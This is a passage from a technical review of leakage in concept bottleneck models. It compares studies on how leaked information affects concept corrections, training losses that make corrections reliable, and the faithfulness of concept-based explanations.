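The leaky model loses a quarter of its accuracy when its concepts are corrected, but its S_int is 0. Any label predictor given only the true A and B would have the same accuracy limit, so the comparison cancels out the loss of Z. S_int measures how badly a model uses true concept values, but not how much accuracy it loses when corrections erase information missing from the concept list.

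To show that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, Parisini and colleagues selected pairs of models that were almost equally accurate on concepts and labels.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
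| dSprites | logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

On 3dshapes, the model with the lower concept weight drops from 100% accuracy to about 33% when a user supplies the true value of every concept, even though a label predictor trained on the true concepts is always right. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because both models pass probabilities to the label predictor and differ only in the concept weight. With logits, the result of a correction also depends on the number chosen to represent "yes".

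All three concept lists are complete, so the losses must come from label predictors that learned to use something other than plain concept values, as in the impure and exclusive-or examples. In each pair, the model with the larger loss also had higher CTL (excess label information in single scores) and ICL (excess information shared between scores). The Oracle Impurity Score was too noisy to distinguish the models. These are single models chosen for their contrast, so they show that such a gap can occur, but not how often.

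Parisini and colleagues then trained soft and logit models at many concept weights and calculated how strongly each leakage score correlated with S_int. They included versions of the synthetic datasets with more strongly related concepts.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
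| dSprites, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL's correlation with the loss is statistically significant at the 5% level on every dataset. ICL's correlation is not significant on the more strongly related versions of TabularToy and dSprites, and it narrowly misses significance on HAM10K (p = 0.054). A linear relationship with CTL accounts for about half of the variation in loss on CUB and a quarter on HAM10K (the squared correlations), so a model's leakage score helps predict how it will respond to corrections but leaves much of the difference between models unexplained.

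These correlations across trained models don't show that leakage caused the losses. Lowering the concept weight increases leakage, but it also makes the scores less constrained to stay near 0 and 1, so the inserted true values differ more from the scores the label predictor was trained on. An experiment that changed only the leaked information in the scores would give better evidence of cause.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that leakage between concepts and the label matters more than leakage between concepts, because the correlations were generally higher for CTL. But they calculated these correlations with complete concept lists, where any excess in CTL must be information about other named concepts. The results fit equally well with the possibility that impurity does most damage when the extra information also helps to predict the label.

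### Twenty-two concepts or 112

Espinosa Zarlenga compared how leaky models respond to corrections on two versions of CUB, one with 22 concepts and one with the usual 112. With 22, correcting more concepts did not raise the label accuracy of several models, including a jointly trained logit model, a model with 500 unnamed units alongside the concepts, and a concept embedding model trained without random corrections. Other leaky models, such as one with a small residual channel and a concept embedding model trained with random corrections, responded about as well as, or better than, the independently trained model he used as a nearly leak-free baseline.

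When Espinosa Zarlenga used all 112 concepts, every leaky model became more accurate as he corrected it. The models that had failed with the shorter concept list still gained less than the baseline, and the concept embedding model trained without practice corrections gained very little. He concludes that an incomplete concept list probably makes several kinds of leaky model unresponsive to corrections, though to different degrees.

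Part of this pattern follows from the majority task. When the concept list is short, a concept's score may contain the model's only information about a missing concept, and correcting the score destroys that information. The true values can replace everything a correction removes when the list is complete.

Lost information is probably not the whole explanation, though. Parisini and colleagues' label predictor reached 83.6% accuracy from the true values of the 22 concepts, while Espinosa Zarlenga reports 73.3% for one of his leaky models before any corrections. A model that used the true values well would probably have had room to improve, although Espinosa Zarlenga's linear label predictors may have a lower maximum accuracy. The full and short concept lists also differ in more than completeness, because the user can correct 28 groups of concepts on the full list and only seven on the short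 one. Testing a short list with a label that depended only on its concepts would separate the effect of incompleteness from the effect of having fewer groups to correct.

The model with 500 unnamed units must have failed for another reason, since corrections don't overwrite those units. Its label predictor probably relied mostly on them and gave the named concepts little weight. Koh and colleagues had raised this worry about residual channels, but Havasi and colleagues found no such problem with their own. On CUB, they trained models with 100 unnamed yes/no units and different numbers of concept groups. Corrections were less effective with only one or two groups, but with more groups they soon worked as well as in a model trained on the complete list. On hospital records, corrections worked equally well regardless of the number of groups. One likely reason is that the label predictor in these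 models learns from the true concept values alongside the unnamed units, so a corrected concept resembles its training data.

Havasi and colleagues' results for models without a residual channel are harder to reconcile with the 112-concept experiment. The researchers tested soft models on the full CUB list and on records from the MIMIC-III hospital database, where the task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15. Both concept lists are complete, the hospital list because its 22 concepts, such as "severe hypotension", determine the score. But the label accuracy of sequentially and jointly trained soft models fell quickly as they corrected more concepts, and these models still made mistakes when every concept was correct.

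Differences in the concept weight might explain why jointly trained models fared worse in one study than in the other. Havasi and colleagues tried weights from 1 down to 0.001. At 0.01, their CUB model identified 82.1% of the birds but predicted all 112 concepts correctly on only 0.1% of images, so replacing its scores with true values would have changed the label predictor's input on almost every image. But sequential training has no such weight, so the weight can't explain why the sequential models also declined.

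Independently trained soft models have the same kind of encoder as the sequential models, but they improved with corrections. The sequential models' decline must therefore come from the information their label predictor had learned to use.

Corrections can reduce accuracy even when the concept list is complete, but incompleteness limits how much a better label predictor could help. If the list is incomplete and a full correction overwrites all the leaked information, no label predictor can be more accurate than the true concepts allow. If the list is complete, the corrected concepts contain everything the task needs, and the loss of accuracy depends on whether the label predictor can use them.

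### Why a good response doesn't rule out leakage

Parisini and colleagues rightly warn that a good response to corrections doesn't rule out leakage. They also regard a poor response as a reliable sign of leakage, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the photographs in the majority task were too dark to show Z, so that Z's score was random noise. A sequentially trained label predictor would learn to ignore the score, so correcting Z wouldn't help, and the model's S_int would be 0.25 without any leakage.

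Concept embedding models can respond well to corrections despite leakage, because a correction only selects a concept's "present" or "absent" vector. If both vectors contain some other information Z, the label predictor still receives Z after the correction, whereas overwriting a single score would have erased it. Parisini and colleagues found that these models can have an S_int of zero despite severe label leakage. They also cite an earlier result on CUB, in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left the models' label accuracy essentially unchanged.

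Training can also make such a model respond well to corrections through what Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage. A vector is aligned if it matches the concept's true value, so the "present" vector is aligned when the bird has black wings, and the "absent" vector is aligned when it doesn't. Whenever a concept is corrected during training, the label predictor receives only the aligned vector. The encoder can then reduce the label loss by making aligned vectors more informative about the label than unaligned ones.

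The encoder can do this even when it can't identify the aligned vector, which is when it needs correcting, because it can prepare an answer for each possibility. Suppose a blurred photograph shows either a raven or a brown hawk. The "present" vector for "black wings" could encode "raven" and the "absent" vector "hawk". When a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black, the correction selects the vector that already encodes the right species. Label accuracy rises without the label predictor needing a general rule about how wing colour relates to species.

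Parisini and colleagues measure alignment leakage by calculating how much more label information the aligned vectors carry than the unaligned ones. They do this separately for "present" and "absent" vectors and add the two differences. The total was clearly above zero on TabularToy and CUB, and larger when the concept weight was high and corrections during training were frequent. They found no alignment leakage on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K, so training with corrections does not always cause it.

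Parisini and colleagues suggest that mechanisms of this kind may explain why concept embedding models respond well to corrections when trained with them, and only mildly otherwise. Espinosa Zarlenga instead attributes the difference to the label predictor learning, during this training, to use the part of the representation that a correction changes. The two explanations are compatible, and measuring label accuracy alone can't distinguish them. For a birdwatcher who only wants the right species, the difference between them may not matter as long as new photographs resemble the training data.

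### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Espinosa Zarlenga defends some forms of leakage but accepts that leakage may severely affect intervenability under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the training data. He cites *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), which he wrote with Dominici and colleagues. His 22- and 112-concept experiments don't test for this problem because their training and test photographs come from the same dataset.

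The majority task shows how it could arise. Suppose that new lighting makes every photograph of Z look like its opposite, while A and B remain clear. The residual model is wrong whenever A and B differ, so its accuracy falls to 50%. Correcting A and B doesn't help, because the error is in the residual channel. The leaky model's accuracy also falls to 50%, but setting A and B to their true values overwrites the misleading information about Z and raises accuracy to 75%.

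A design that keeps corrections from overwriting leaked information therefore also preserves that information when it is wrong. The same applies to concept embedding models, since a correction only selects one of two vectors that the encoder computed from the unfamiliar image. With real images the damage could be worse than in this example, because a label predictor given unfamiliar values may also make mistakes when the named concepts would have been enough to determine the label.

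Espinosa Zarlenga considers the safety concerns about leakage legitimate but not specific to concept-based models, and he leaves them to research on general robustness. His argument is more convincing for shortcut learning, where a network relies on accidental patterns in its training data, than for failed corrections, where the label stays wrong after a user corrects the concepts. An ordinary network may also misclassify an unfamiliar photograph, but it doesn't offer users concepts to correct.

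## Whether leakage can be made harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model can leak and still respond well to corrections, and that designers have little choice but to allow leakage when the concept list is incomplete. Without leakage, a model can be no more accurate than its true concepts allow, and often nobody can supply more concepts to raise that limit.

In an experiment by Marcou and colleagues on the animal dataset AwA2, a model exceeded the accuracy that its concepts alone allow. They kept 9 of the 85 concepts. A linear classifier given the true values of those nine identified 76.2% of the animals, and two models that pass on only predicted yes/no concepts managed about 68%. A model with 20 extra unnamed units reached 91.8%, close to the 92.5% of a network without concepts. Each kind of animal has a single concept profile, and a linear classifier can separate any set of distinct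 yes/no profiles, so 76.2% should be near the limit for any classifier that uses only those nine concepts. The model with unnamed units must therefore have leaked other information.

### Sufficiency and localization

Benign leakage is Espinosa Zarlenga's term for leakage that restores accuracy without spoiling corrections. He assumes that each concept's representation Ĉ_i has two parts: V_i, which a correction replaces, and R_i, which it leaves alone. In a model with a residual channel, V_i is the concept's score, and the channel serves as the other part for every concept. With R for all the R_i together and "rest" for all concepts except number i, leakage is benign if two conditions hold approximately:

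sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

localization: I(Y;V_i|R_i,Ĉ_rest) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C_rest), for every concept i

Sufficiency means that the residual part holds all the label information that the input has and the true concepts lack. Localization means that the label information a concept contributes is in the part that a correction replaces. If the residual part held a second copy of the concept, V_i would add no further label information, and the left-hand side would be zero.

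The majority task from the worked example illustrates what the conditions allow. The label is the majority of A, B and Z. The model has clean scores for A and B, and the content of the residual channel can vary. All figures are in bits.

| Residual channel carries | Sufficiency: I(Y;R&#124;C), target 0.5 | Localization of A: I(Y;V_A&#124;R,V_B), target 0.311 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.311 |
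| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The label itself | 0.5 | 0 |

The empty channel fails sufficiency. The channel that carries the label passes sufficiency but fails localization. It should fail, because a label predictor could copy the label from the channel and ignore A and B.

The channel that carries Z is the best of the three designs, with 100% accuracy before and after any correction, yet it misses the localization target by 0.19 bits. This is because knowing Z makes A more informative about the majority, and the formula treats the residual part as known only on the left-hand side. The formula therefore shows a mismatch whenever a missing concept and a named one interact in the label. How much this matters depends on how loosely one reads "approximately", which the definition does not specify.

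### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint training loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(label predicted after setting every concept to its true value, true label)

For each training image, the model makes its usual prediction and then a second one with all the concepts corrected, and training penalises errors in both. In an ordinary bottleneck model, giving overwhelming weight to the second prediction's loss amounts to independent training, because the label predictor then learns only from true concept values. In a model with a residual channel, the label predictor also learns from whatever the channel carries. The second prediction needs only another pass through the label predictor, and it lengthened training by about 10% for a concept embedding model.

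A theorem links this loss to sufficiency under three assumptions. Correcting every concept must leave the label predictor with exactly the true concepts C and the residual part R. The label loss must be the usual −ln p penalty. And the label predictor must be flexible enough to express the true probabilities of the labels given C and R. The lowest average loss that any label predictor can then reach is the uncertainty that remains:

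lowest L_int = H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so an encoder can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C). The bound derived earlier caps this at I(Y;X|C), so minimising the loss pushes the residual part towards sufficiency.

The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real models. If a correction overwrites a concept's entire score, no residual part remains, so the loss can train the label predictor to use true values but can't preserve missing information. The flexibility assumption is also doubtful for the models Espinosa Zarlenga trained, most of which have linear label predictors.

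The theorem also doesn't address localization. In the majority task, the lowest possible loss is 0.5 bits with an empty channel and zero with a channel that carries either Z or the label. The full-correction loss therefore can't be used to distinguish a channel that carries Z from one that carries the label.

Espinosa Zarlenga still expects localization, and hypothesizes that it happens because neural networks tend to settle on simpler solutions when several fit the data. If every correction puts the true value of "black wings" in the same place, the simpler solution is to read wing colour there and use the rest of the representation for everything else. A model that didn't use that place would have to predict the concept and also encode it again somewhere else.

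As evidence, he took an ordinary network with no concept loss, picked 22 units in its second-to-last layer, and overwrote them with true concept values during training, as if they were concept scores. The trained network responded to corrections. The 22 units also learned to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, without being directly trained to do so. This supports the hypothesis, but his concept-trained models reached 0.94, so without a concept loss, training localized the concepts only partly.

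### The reduced bird task

His main test used the 22-concept version of CUB and a hybrid model, an ordinary bottleneck with a 500-unit residual channel. As the previous section described, this model had barely responded to corrections. He retrained it with a weight of 5 on the full-correction loss and compared it with an independently trained model, his nearly leak-free baseline.

| | Hybrid model with full-correction loss | Independent model |
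|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy before corrections | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.9365 | 0.9390 |

The hybrid model was far more accurate, its concept predictions were almost as good, and its accuracy now rose as concepts were corrected. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected. The full-correction loss also made jointly trained logit models and concept embedding models trained without random corrections respond to corrections.

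However, most of the independent model's errors come from mispredicted concepts, so the gap of 26 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of incompleteness. A linear classifier that Marcou and colleagues trained on the true values of 22 CUB concepts identified 84.9% of the birds, so perfect concept predictions could in principle have closed the whole gap without leakage. After corrections, the hybrid model is more accurate than a model that has all the true concept values, which is better evidence that leakage can be useful.

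Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiments on four more tasks, including a CUB version with all 312 noisy attributes and one with machine-generated concepts. On all four, models whose residual part is kept after a correction became highly responsive to corrections. For a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, he also trained a version that randomly switched off 75% of the residual units at a time during training, to keep them from memorising images. On AwA2 with nine concepts, jointly trained models with one probability per concept beat the independent model before corrections but lost accuracy as corrections began. Correcting a concept in these models destroys the leaked information, so the training loss couldn't protect it.

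He didn't estimate sufficiency or localization for any of these models, and he thinks the localization terms are probably intractable for large representations. He showed that the loss produces accurate, responsive models. It may do so by producing benign leakage, as he defines it, but this is still an inference.

### Objections in principle

Parisini and colleagues would declare a task unsuitable when its concepts are insufficient and no more are available. They accept that a residual channel can in principle supply missing information while the named concepts keep their meaning, but they worry that the model will come to rely on the channel so heavily that it bypasses the concepts and works like an ordinary network. They add that nobody yet has a general way to interpret the channel's unnamed units, which they consider a particular problem in high-risk uses.

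The full-correction loss does more to ensure that a model uses its concepts than to let people see and correct what leaks. A model that gains accuracy from corrections is clearly using its concepts. But in the cancer example, a channel that picked up traces of metastasis would still influence the treatment without the clinician being able to see or correct it. Parisini and colleagues count a model as interpretable only if its output can be traced to the named concepts, and an unnamed unit doesn't meet that standard, whatever loss is used in training.

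Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take the intermediate position described earlier, tolerating controlled label leakage but not impurity. Localization partly enforces this, because a copy of "black tail" in another concept's residual part would make the tail's own score redundant. But localization only concerns information relevant to the label. If tail colour didn't help identify the species, the copy would go undetected and would still mislead a user reading the other concept's representation.

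Espinosa Zarlenga cites research on language models as an example of a more relaxed attitude to leakage. Researchers in that field look for internal features that each respond to a single concept, so that they can adjust one behaviour without disturbing the others. They assume that the network also holds much other information, and they try to locate a concept rather than remove everything else. He regards localization as a formal version of that aim.

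### When a correct value makes the prediction worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026) that the two conditions don't prevent harmful corrections, which they define as corrections that raise the average label loss.

The proof uses one named concept C and one missing factor U, both fair coins, and a numerical label Y = C + b × U. The encoder gets C wrong with a small probability p. The residual channel records whether the *predicted* concept differs from U. The label predictor compares the predicted concept with the residual to recover U, then computes the label.

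With p = 0.01 and b = 10, the model still recovers U when the encoder gets C wrong, so its answer is off by 1 and the average squared error is 0.01. If a user corrects C, the channel still describes the old, wrong prediction. The comparison then gives the opposite of U, the answer is off by 10, and the average squared error rises to 1. Localization holds exactly, and sufficiency misses its target by only about 0.08 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. Even when p is small enough to make sufficiency nearly exact, increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large.

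The theorem is limited in two ways. It covers only approximate sufficiency, because the gap closes completely only when the encoder makes no errors. The harm is also in the size of the errors. The model is wrong on the same 1% of cases before and after the correction, so a test of accuracy would not detect the harm.

A simpler example, invented here, avoids both limits. Let C be a fair coin flip, and let the label Y equal C. The predicted concept V is wrong with probability p, independently of C. The residual channel R is 1 if V is wrong and 0 otherwise. The label predictor outputs the exclusive or of V and R, which flips V whenever R is 1.

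Sufficiency holds exactly because C determines the label, so I(Y;R|C) and I(Y;X|C) are both zero. Localization also holds exactly. Given R, the predicted concept V determines the label, so I(Y;V|R) is 1 bit, the same as I(Y;C). Before any correction, the model always predicts the right label because the label predictor undoes the errors in V. After a wrong V is corrected, R still indicates an error, so the label predictor flips the correct value. The error rate therefore rises from 0 to p.

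This example's concept list is complete, so there is no label leakage to call benign. To introduce label leakage, add a fair coin U that the list omits, let the label specify both C and U, and let the channel carry U alongside the error bit. I(Y;R|C) and I(Y;X|C) are then both 1 bit, localization still holds exactly, and corrections do the same damage.

In this example, no label predictor can always be right both before and after the correction. When V and R are both 1, the true concept is 0 if nobody has corrected it and 1 if somebody has, but the predictor receives the same inputs in both cases. A predictor that ignored the error bit would be right after every correction but wrong with probability p before it. The full-correction loss favours that predictor if this loss is weighted more heavily than the ordinary label loss. More probably, training would make V itself accurate, because an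 encoder that can detect its own errors could use the same information to avoid them. The example proves that the conditions don't guarantee safe corrections, but it doesn't show that trained models often fail this way.

None of this contradicts the original claim by Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-authored the theorem. He had already written that no property of the representations alone can make a model responsive to corrections, because the response also depends on the label predictor. He called benign leakage necessary but not sufficient for accuracy and intervenability. Even "necessary" is too strong if the formulas are taken literally, as the example of the channel carrying Z showed. A copy of a concept in the channel also violates localization, but it is harmless if the label predictor ignores it.

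### Residual channels that repeat the concepts

In the two-bit example, resetting the error bit after a user corrects the concept would fix the problem. Ordinary residual channels stay fixed during corrections, but Marcou and colleagues designed one that changes during them.

Their model treats the logits of the concepts and of the unnamed units as jointly Gaussian, which means that for every image it predicts an average for each logit and a covariance for each pair. When a user corrects a concept, the model updates everything that covaries with it. For one concept and one unnamed unit, the rule is

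new average for the unit = old average + (covariance / concept's variance) × (corrected logit − predicted logit)

If the covariance is 2, the variance is 4 and a correction moves the concept's logit from −1 to 3, the unit's average rises by 2.

On the 22-concept CUB, their model with 20 unnamed units identified 68.2% of the birds before corrections and over 90% with every concept corrected, which is more than the true concepts alone allow. They had also trained it with the full-correction loss. Without that loss, corrections still improved the accuracy of the model with 20 units but barely changed it with 500 units. With the loss, corrections greatly improved accuracy at both sizes. The concept predictions were about equally good in all cases, so the difference came from how much the label predictor used the corrected concepts.

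The curve may be flat because a large channel repeats the named concepts, so the label predictor can work without the scores. Marcou and colleagues warn that units too strongly tied to the concepts may largely replicate them, but they didn't measure how often this happens. The spare unit that Mahinpei and colleagues added to their two-concept model sometimes carried information about the named concepts, so duplication can occur even in a very small channel.

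The updating rule helps with duplication only if the model has learned the right covariance. It uses the covariance within a single image, which describes how errors in the two logits vary together. But a unit can also vary with a concept across images through its predicted average, with hardly any covariance within each image, which Marcou and colleagues mention as a limitation. Such a unit would be a copy of the concept and would keep its old value after the concept is corrected.

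### Correcting only some of the concepts

A birdwatcher given 112 concepts will probably check only a handful. The full-correction loss trains the model for when every concept is right, and the ordinary label loss trains it for when none has been corrected, but neither covers when only some have been corrected.

Correcting only some of the concepts can be worse than correcting none or all of them, even without leakage. Suppose a model looks at photographs of two coins. The concepts are whether each coin shows heads or tails, and the label is whether the coins match. In 10% of the photographs, glare makes heads look like tails and tails look like heads on both coins. The model gets both concepts wrong in these photographs but the label right, since two reversed coins match exactly when the originals do. Correcting one coin makes the label wrong, and correcting the second makes it right again.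 A different label predictor wouldn't solve this, because a half-corrected pair looks just like an ordinary one.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, label loss after one more correction − label loss before it)

The number of possible states doubles with every added concept, so training samples a few at random by choosing how many concepts are already correct, which ones they are, and which to correct next. This loss can change the residual channel and the label predictor but not the concept scores, because otherwise the model might make corrections seem more useful by predicting the concepts less well.

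The first test of both losses used synthetic data with five named concepts, where all 32 states and all 120 orders of correction could be checked. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state, one with a higher average label loss than the uncorrected model. The full-correction loss made the fully corrected state better than the starting point, but some intermediate states were still harmful. Adding the monotonic loss cut the worst of that harm by up to 99.7%. On its own, the monotonic loss was less effective at improving the fully corrected state.

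The CUB experiment used 80 lists of 50 concepts drawn from the 312 attributes. Three hybrid models were trained on each list, with 32 unnamed units and image features from a pretrained network. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198 in models trained without either extra loss, but lowered it by 0.0019 in those trained with the full-correction loss. The concepts in every model were then corrected in 512 random orders.

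| | Full-correction loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that pass through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest harm in a partly corrected state, average over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species accuracy before corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Mean squared error of concept scores | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The percentages in the first row make the harm seem greater than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss at any of its 49 intermediate states exceeds the starting loss by more than 0.00000001. The largest harm is the maximum over about 25,000 sampled states per model, and a rise of 0.0054 in average loss lowers the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right species by about 0.5% of its value. However, averaging over 2,374 test photographs can hide large increases in loss on a few of them behind small decreases on the rest, so the average doesn't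 show how much harm a birdwatcher with one photograph might see.

The corrections also came from the original crowdworker annotations, not the species-level majority vote. Some were probably wrong about the bird, and those errors, rather than the model, may have caused part of the measured harm.

The two extra losses had little effect on species accuracy, which was 77.94% without them, but the concept scores became less accurate. Their squared error was 0.1410 without the extra losses and about 10% higher with the full-correction loss, and the monotonic loss removed only part of this increase. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model had kept its concept quality almost unchanged, but that was measured by AUC instead of squared error, and AUC depends only on how the scores rank the images.

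Verghese and colleagues also found more harm when the concept list was less complete. They measured a list's incompleteness as the share of uncertainty about the species that remained after a linear classifier had used the true concepts, and it ranged from 60% to 86%. An increase of one standard deviation in incompleteness was associated with increases of 0.13 standard deviations in harm after full correction and 0.19 standard deviations in the share of harmful orders. These associations are statistically clear but modest. Even the most complete of the 80 lists was far from complete, so the experiment can't show how much partial harm would remain with a complete list.

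## Effects on explanations

A concept bottleneck model explains a prediction by listing the concepts it found and, if the label predictor is linear, each concept's contribution, which is its score times its weight for the predicted label. A birdwatcher who reads "raven, because of black wings and large size" may conclude that the bird has black wings, that the black wings contributed to the prediction, and that nothing outside the list did. One of these conclusions may be justified even when the others are not.

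The invented models for the majority task show how the failures affect each conclusion. In the table, the label predictor is assumed to use any extra information it receives.

| Model | A's score is right about A | A's contribution reflects only A | Nothing outside the list affected the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | yes | yes |
| Impure | yes | no | yes |
| Short | yes | yes | yes |
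| Leaky | yes | no | no |
| Residual | yes | yes | no |

All five models are right about whether A is present. Trained models can be too, since leaky and clean models often have nearly the same concept accuracy. The score is less reliable as a measure of confidence. In the impure model, a score of 0.85 for A instead of 0.95 means that B is absent, not that A is less certain, so a user gains nothing by double-checking A because of the lower score.

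Incompleteness alone doesn't hide any of a model's reasons. In the short model, the true label depends on Z, but the prediction depends only on A and B, so the concept list covers all of the model's reasons. The list stops covering them when the missing information reaches the label predictor through a named concept's score or a residual channel.

### Credit for the wrong concept

Suppose that a model for the majority task has clean scores for B and Z, but that its score for A is 0.75 × A + 0.25 × B. This score is at least 0.75 when A is present and at most 0.25 when A is absent, so it is always right about A. A linear label predictor can still recover the number of bits that are 1:

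A + B + Z = 1.33 × (A's score) + 0.67 × (B's score) + 1 × (Z's score)

It predicts 1 when the sum exceeds 1.5 and is never wrong. All three bits matter equally to the label, but A's weight is twice B's. When A is absent and B is present, A's score of 0.25 contributes 0.33 to the sum, so A gets credit that belongs to B.

Mahinpei and colleagues found this kind of distortion in their trained models for the same label. The learned label predictor made one concept appear more important than it is in the true rule. The concepts were independent, which matters because weights are hard to interpret when concepts nearly always occur together, since even clean scores then don't determine how to divide the weight between them.

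Their concept whitening model for recognising digits below 4 gave a more extreme result. The concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" were equally important to this task, but the final-layer weights on the dimensions aligned with them were 0.874 and 0.056. This is weaker evidence, because it comes from a single selected run and a weight also depends on how much its input varies. The model could also have recognised twos from other dimensions.

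Label leakage can lead an explanation to attribute a prediction to a concept that has no relation to the label. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a model's score for "increased tremors" could predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors themselves were not correlated with the disease in the data. They also describe a shop where customers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. About half of each kind of fruit sells, so knowing that something is an apple doesn't help to predict a sale. An "apple" score that varied with the fruit's weight could help, but the explanation would then attribute the sale to the fruit being an apple. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using such cases to improve the concept list with experts' help. In the shop example, the concepts "small apple" and "acidic grapefruit" would predict sales perfectly.

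### A reason missing from the list

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images and can store traces of the cancer's spread in a concept score such as tumour grade. Two patients with high-grade tumours might then have grade scores of 0.88 and 0.96. The clinician sees the same findings for both, but the model might recommend different treatments because it has inferred metastases in only one of them.

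Parisini and colleagues conclude that a clinician can't meaningfully supervise the model, since its decision depends on information that the concepts don't show. She can't safely correct the predicted grade either, because the new value would change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade's clinical meaning.

The leaky model may still be more accurate. With the earlier invented figures, it could choose the right treatment for 90% of patients whose biopsy concepts leave the choice at 50–50. But the clinician may also have a body scan. With a leak-free model, she knows that the recommendation doesn't account for whether the cancer has spread, so she can combine it with the scan herself. With the leaky model, she might count the same evidence twice, or not notice that the recommendation assumes metastases that the scan rules out.

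### What concept embedding models explain

Parisini and colleagues point out that concept embedding models trained on CUB keep essentially the same label accuracy with up to 90% of the concepts removed. At 90%, the explanation a user gets for a prediction contains only about 11 of the original 112 concepts.

Overlap between the concepts could explain part of this. The true values of only 22 concepts are enough for about 84% accuracy. But the independently trained model with 22 concepts reached 47.6%, which suggests that concept embedding models with short lists rely heavily on information that isn't in the lists.

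Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who developed these models, argue that the label prediction depends completely on the concepts because all the information passes through the concept vectors. However, the user sees only a probability for each concept, while the label predictor receives the whole vector. In their plots, the vectors for "has white wings" form separate clusters for birds with and without white wings, and within each cluster, birds of the same species lie close together. The probability can therefore be a reliable sign of white wings even though the vector also contains a lot of information about the species.

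In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a concept embedding model on 28 of the CUB concepts and then used a linear model to predict the other 84 from its vectors. The predictions were 94.3% accurate, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid model with a bottleneck of the same size. They see this as evidence that the vectors are more interpretable, but vectors that leaked the bird's species would also do well on this test, because species determines all the concept labels in this dataset.

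A high concept alignment score is evidence that a representation reveals its concept, but not that it excludes other information. The score groups images by their vectors for a concept and measures how consistently the images in each group share the concept's true value. On CUB, images of the same species share the same concept values, so groups that each contained a single species would be perfectly consistent for every concept. A network trained without concepts had a higher average score on CUB than ordinary bottleneck models with hard or soft scores.

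Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested what happens when a user sets concepts to the wrong values. Concept embedding models lost less accuracy from a few such errors than models with one number per concept, probably because the vector for the wrong value still carries information about the label. This protects users from their own mistakes, but it also suggests that any single concept influences the prediction less than a reader of the explanation might assume. Accuracy still fell as the number of wrong values grew, so the concepts do matter collectively.

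### Whether interpretability is lost

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that testing whether leakage makes models uninterpretable requires a measurable definition of interpretability. He therefore uses measures already common in the field, namely concept accuracy, the response to corrections and the label predictor's weights. His hybrid model with 500 unnamed units, trained with the full-correction loss, predicts concepts about as accurately as the independently trained model and responds better to corrections.

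This is a fair objection to the bare claim that a model is "uninterpretable", but the conclusions at the start of this section are more specific. A researcher can test whether anything outside the list affected a prediction by checking whether the model's predictions differ between images with the same concept values. Parisini and colleagues' definition can be tested in the same way, since it requires a model's output to be traceable "deterministically and uniquely" to the concept activations. The hybrid model doesn't meet this standard, because its accuracy after corrections shows that it also uses information from outside the list.

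Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but argues that leak-free models with incomplete concept lists can't fully explain their predictions either. However, these leak-free models can fully explain their predictions even when they can't explain the true label. In the majority task, the short model can't explain why the true label is 1 when A and B differ, but its own prediction follows entirely from A and B, unlike the leaky model's prediction.

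His practical argument is stronger. Experts also explain their decisions using incomplete sets of concepts, and these explanations are still useful. If both models can explain only part of the task, he sees no reason to choose the one that is much less accurate. A birdwatcher would probably agree, but a clinician who has to combine the model's advice with other evidence might not.

He also cites two user studies to support putting accuracy first. Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that the public values interpretability but prioritizes accuracy, and Papenmeier and colleagues (2019) studied how accuracy and the fidelity of explanations affect users' trust. Preferences and trust are relevant to which model people would choose, but whether a leaky explanation gives people false beliefs about the model is a separate question. A study could test this by asking people to predict the model's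 output from its concepts.

### What the largest weights can show

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the usual measures might not detect whether a model uses concepts as an expert would, so he also compared the label predictors directly. For each species, he took the five bottleneck units with the largest weights in an independently trained model and counted how many were also in the top five of another model.

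| Model compared with the independent model | Average number shared, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Independent model with a different random seed | 4.45 |
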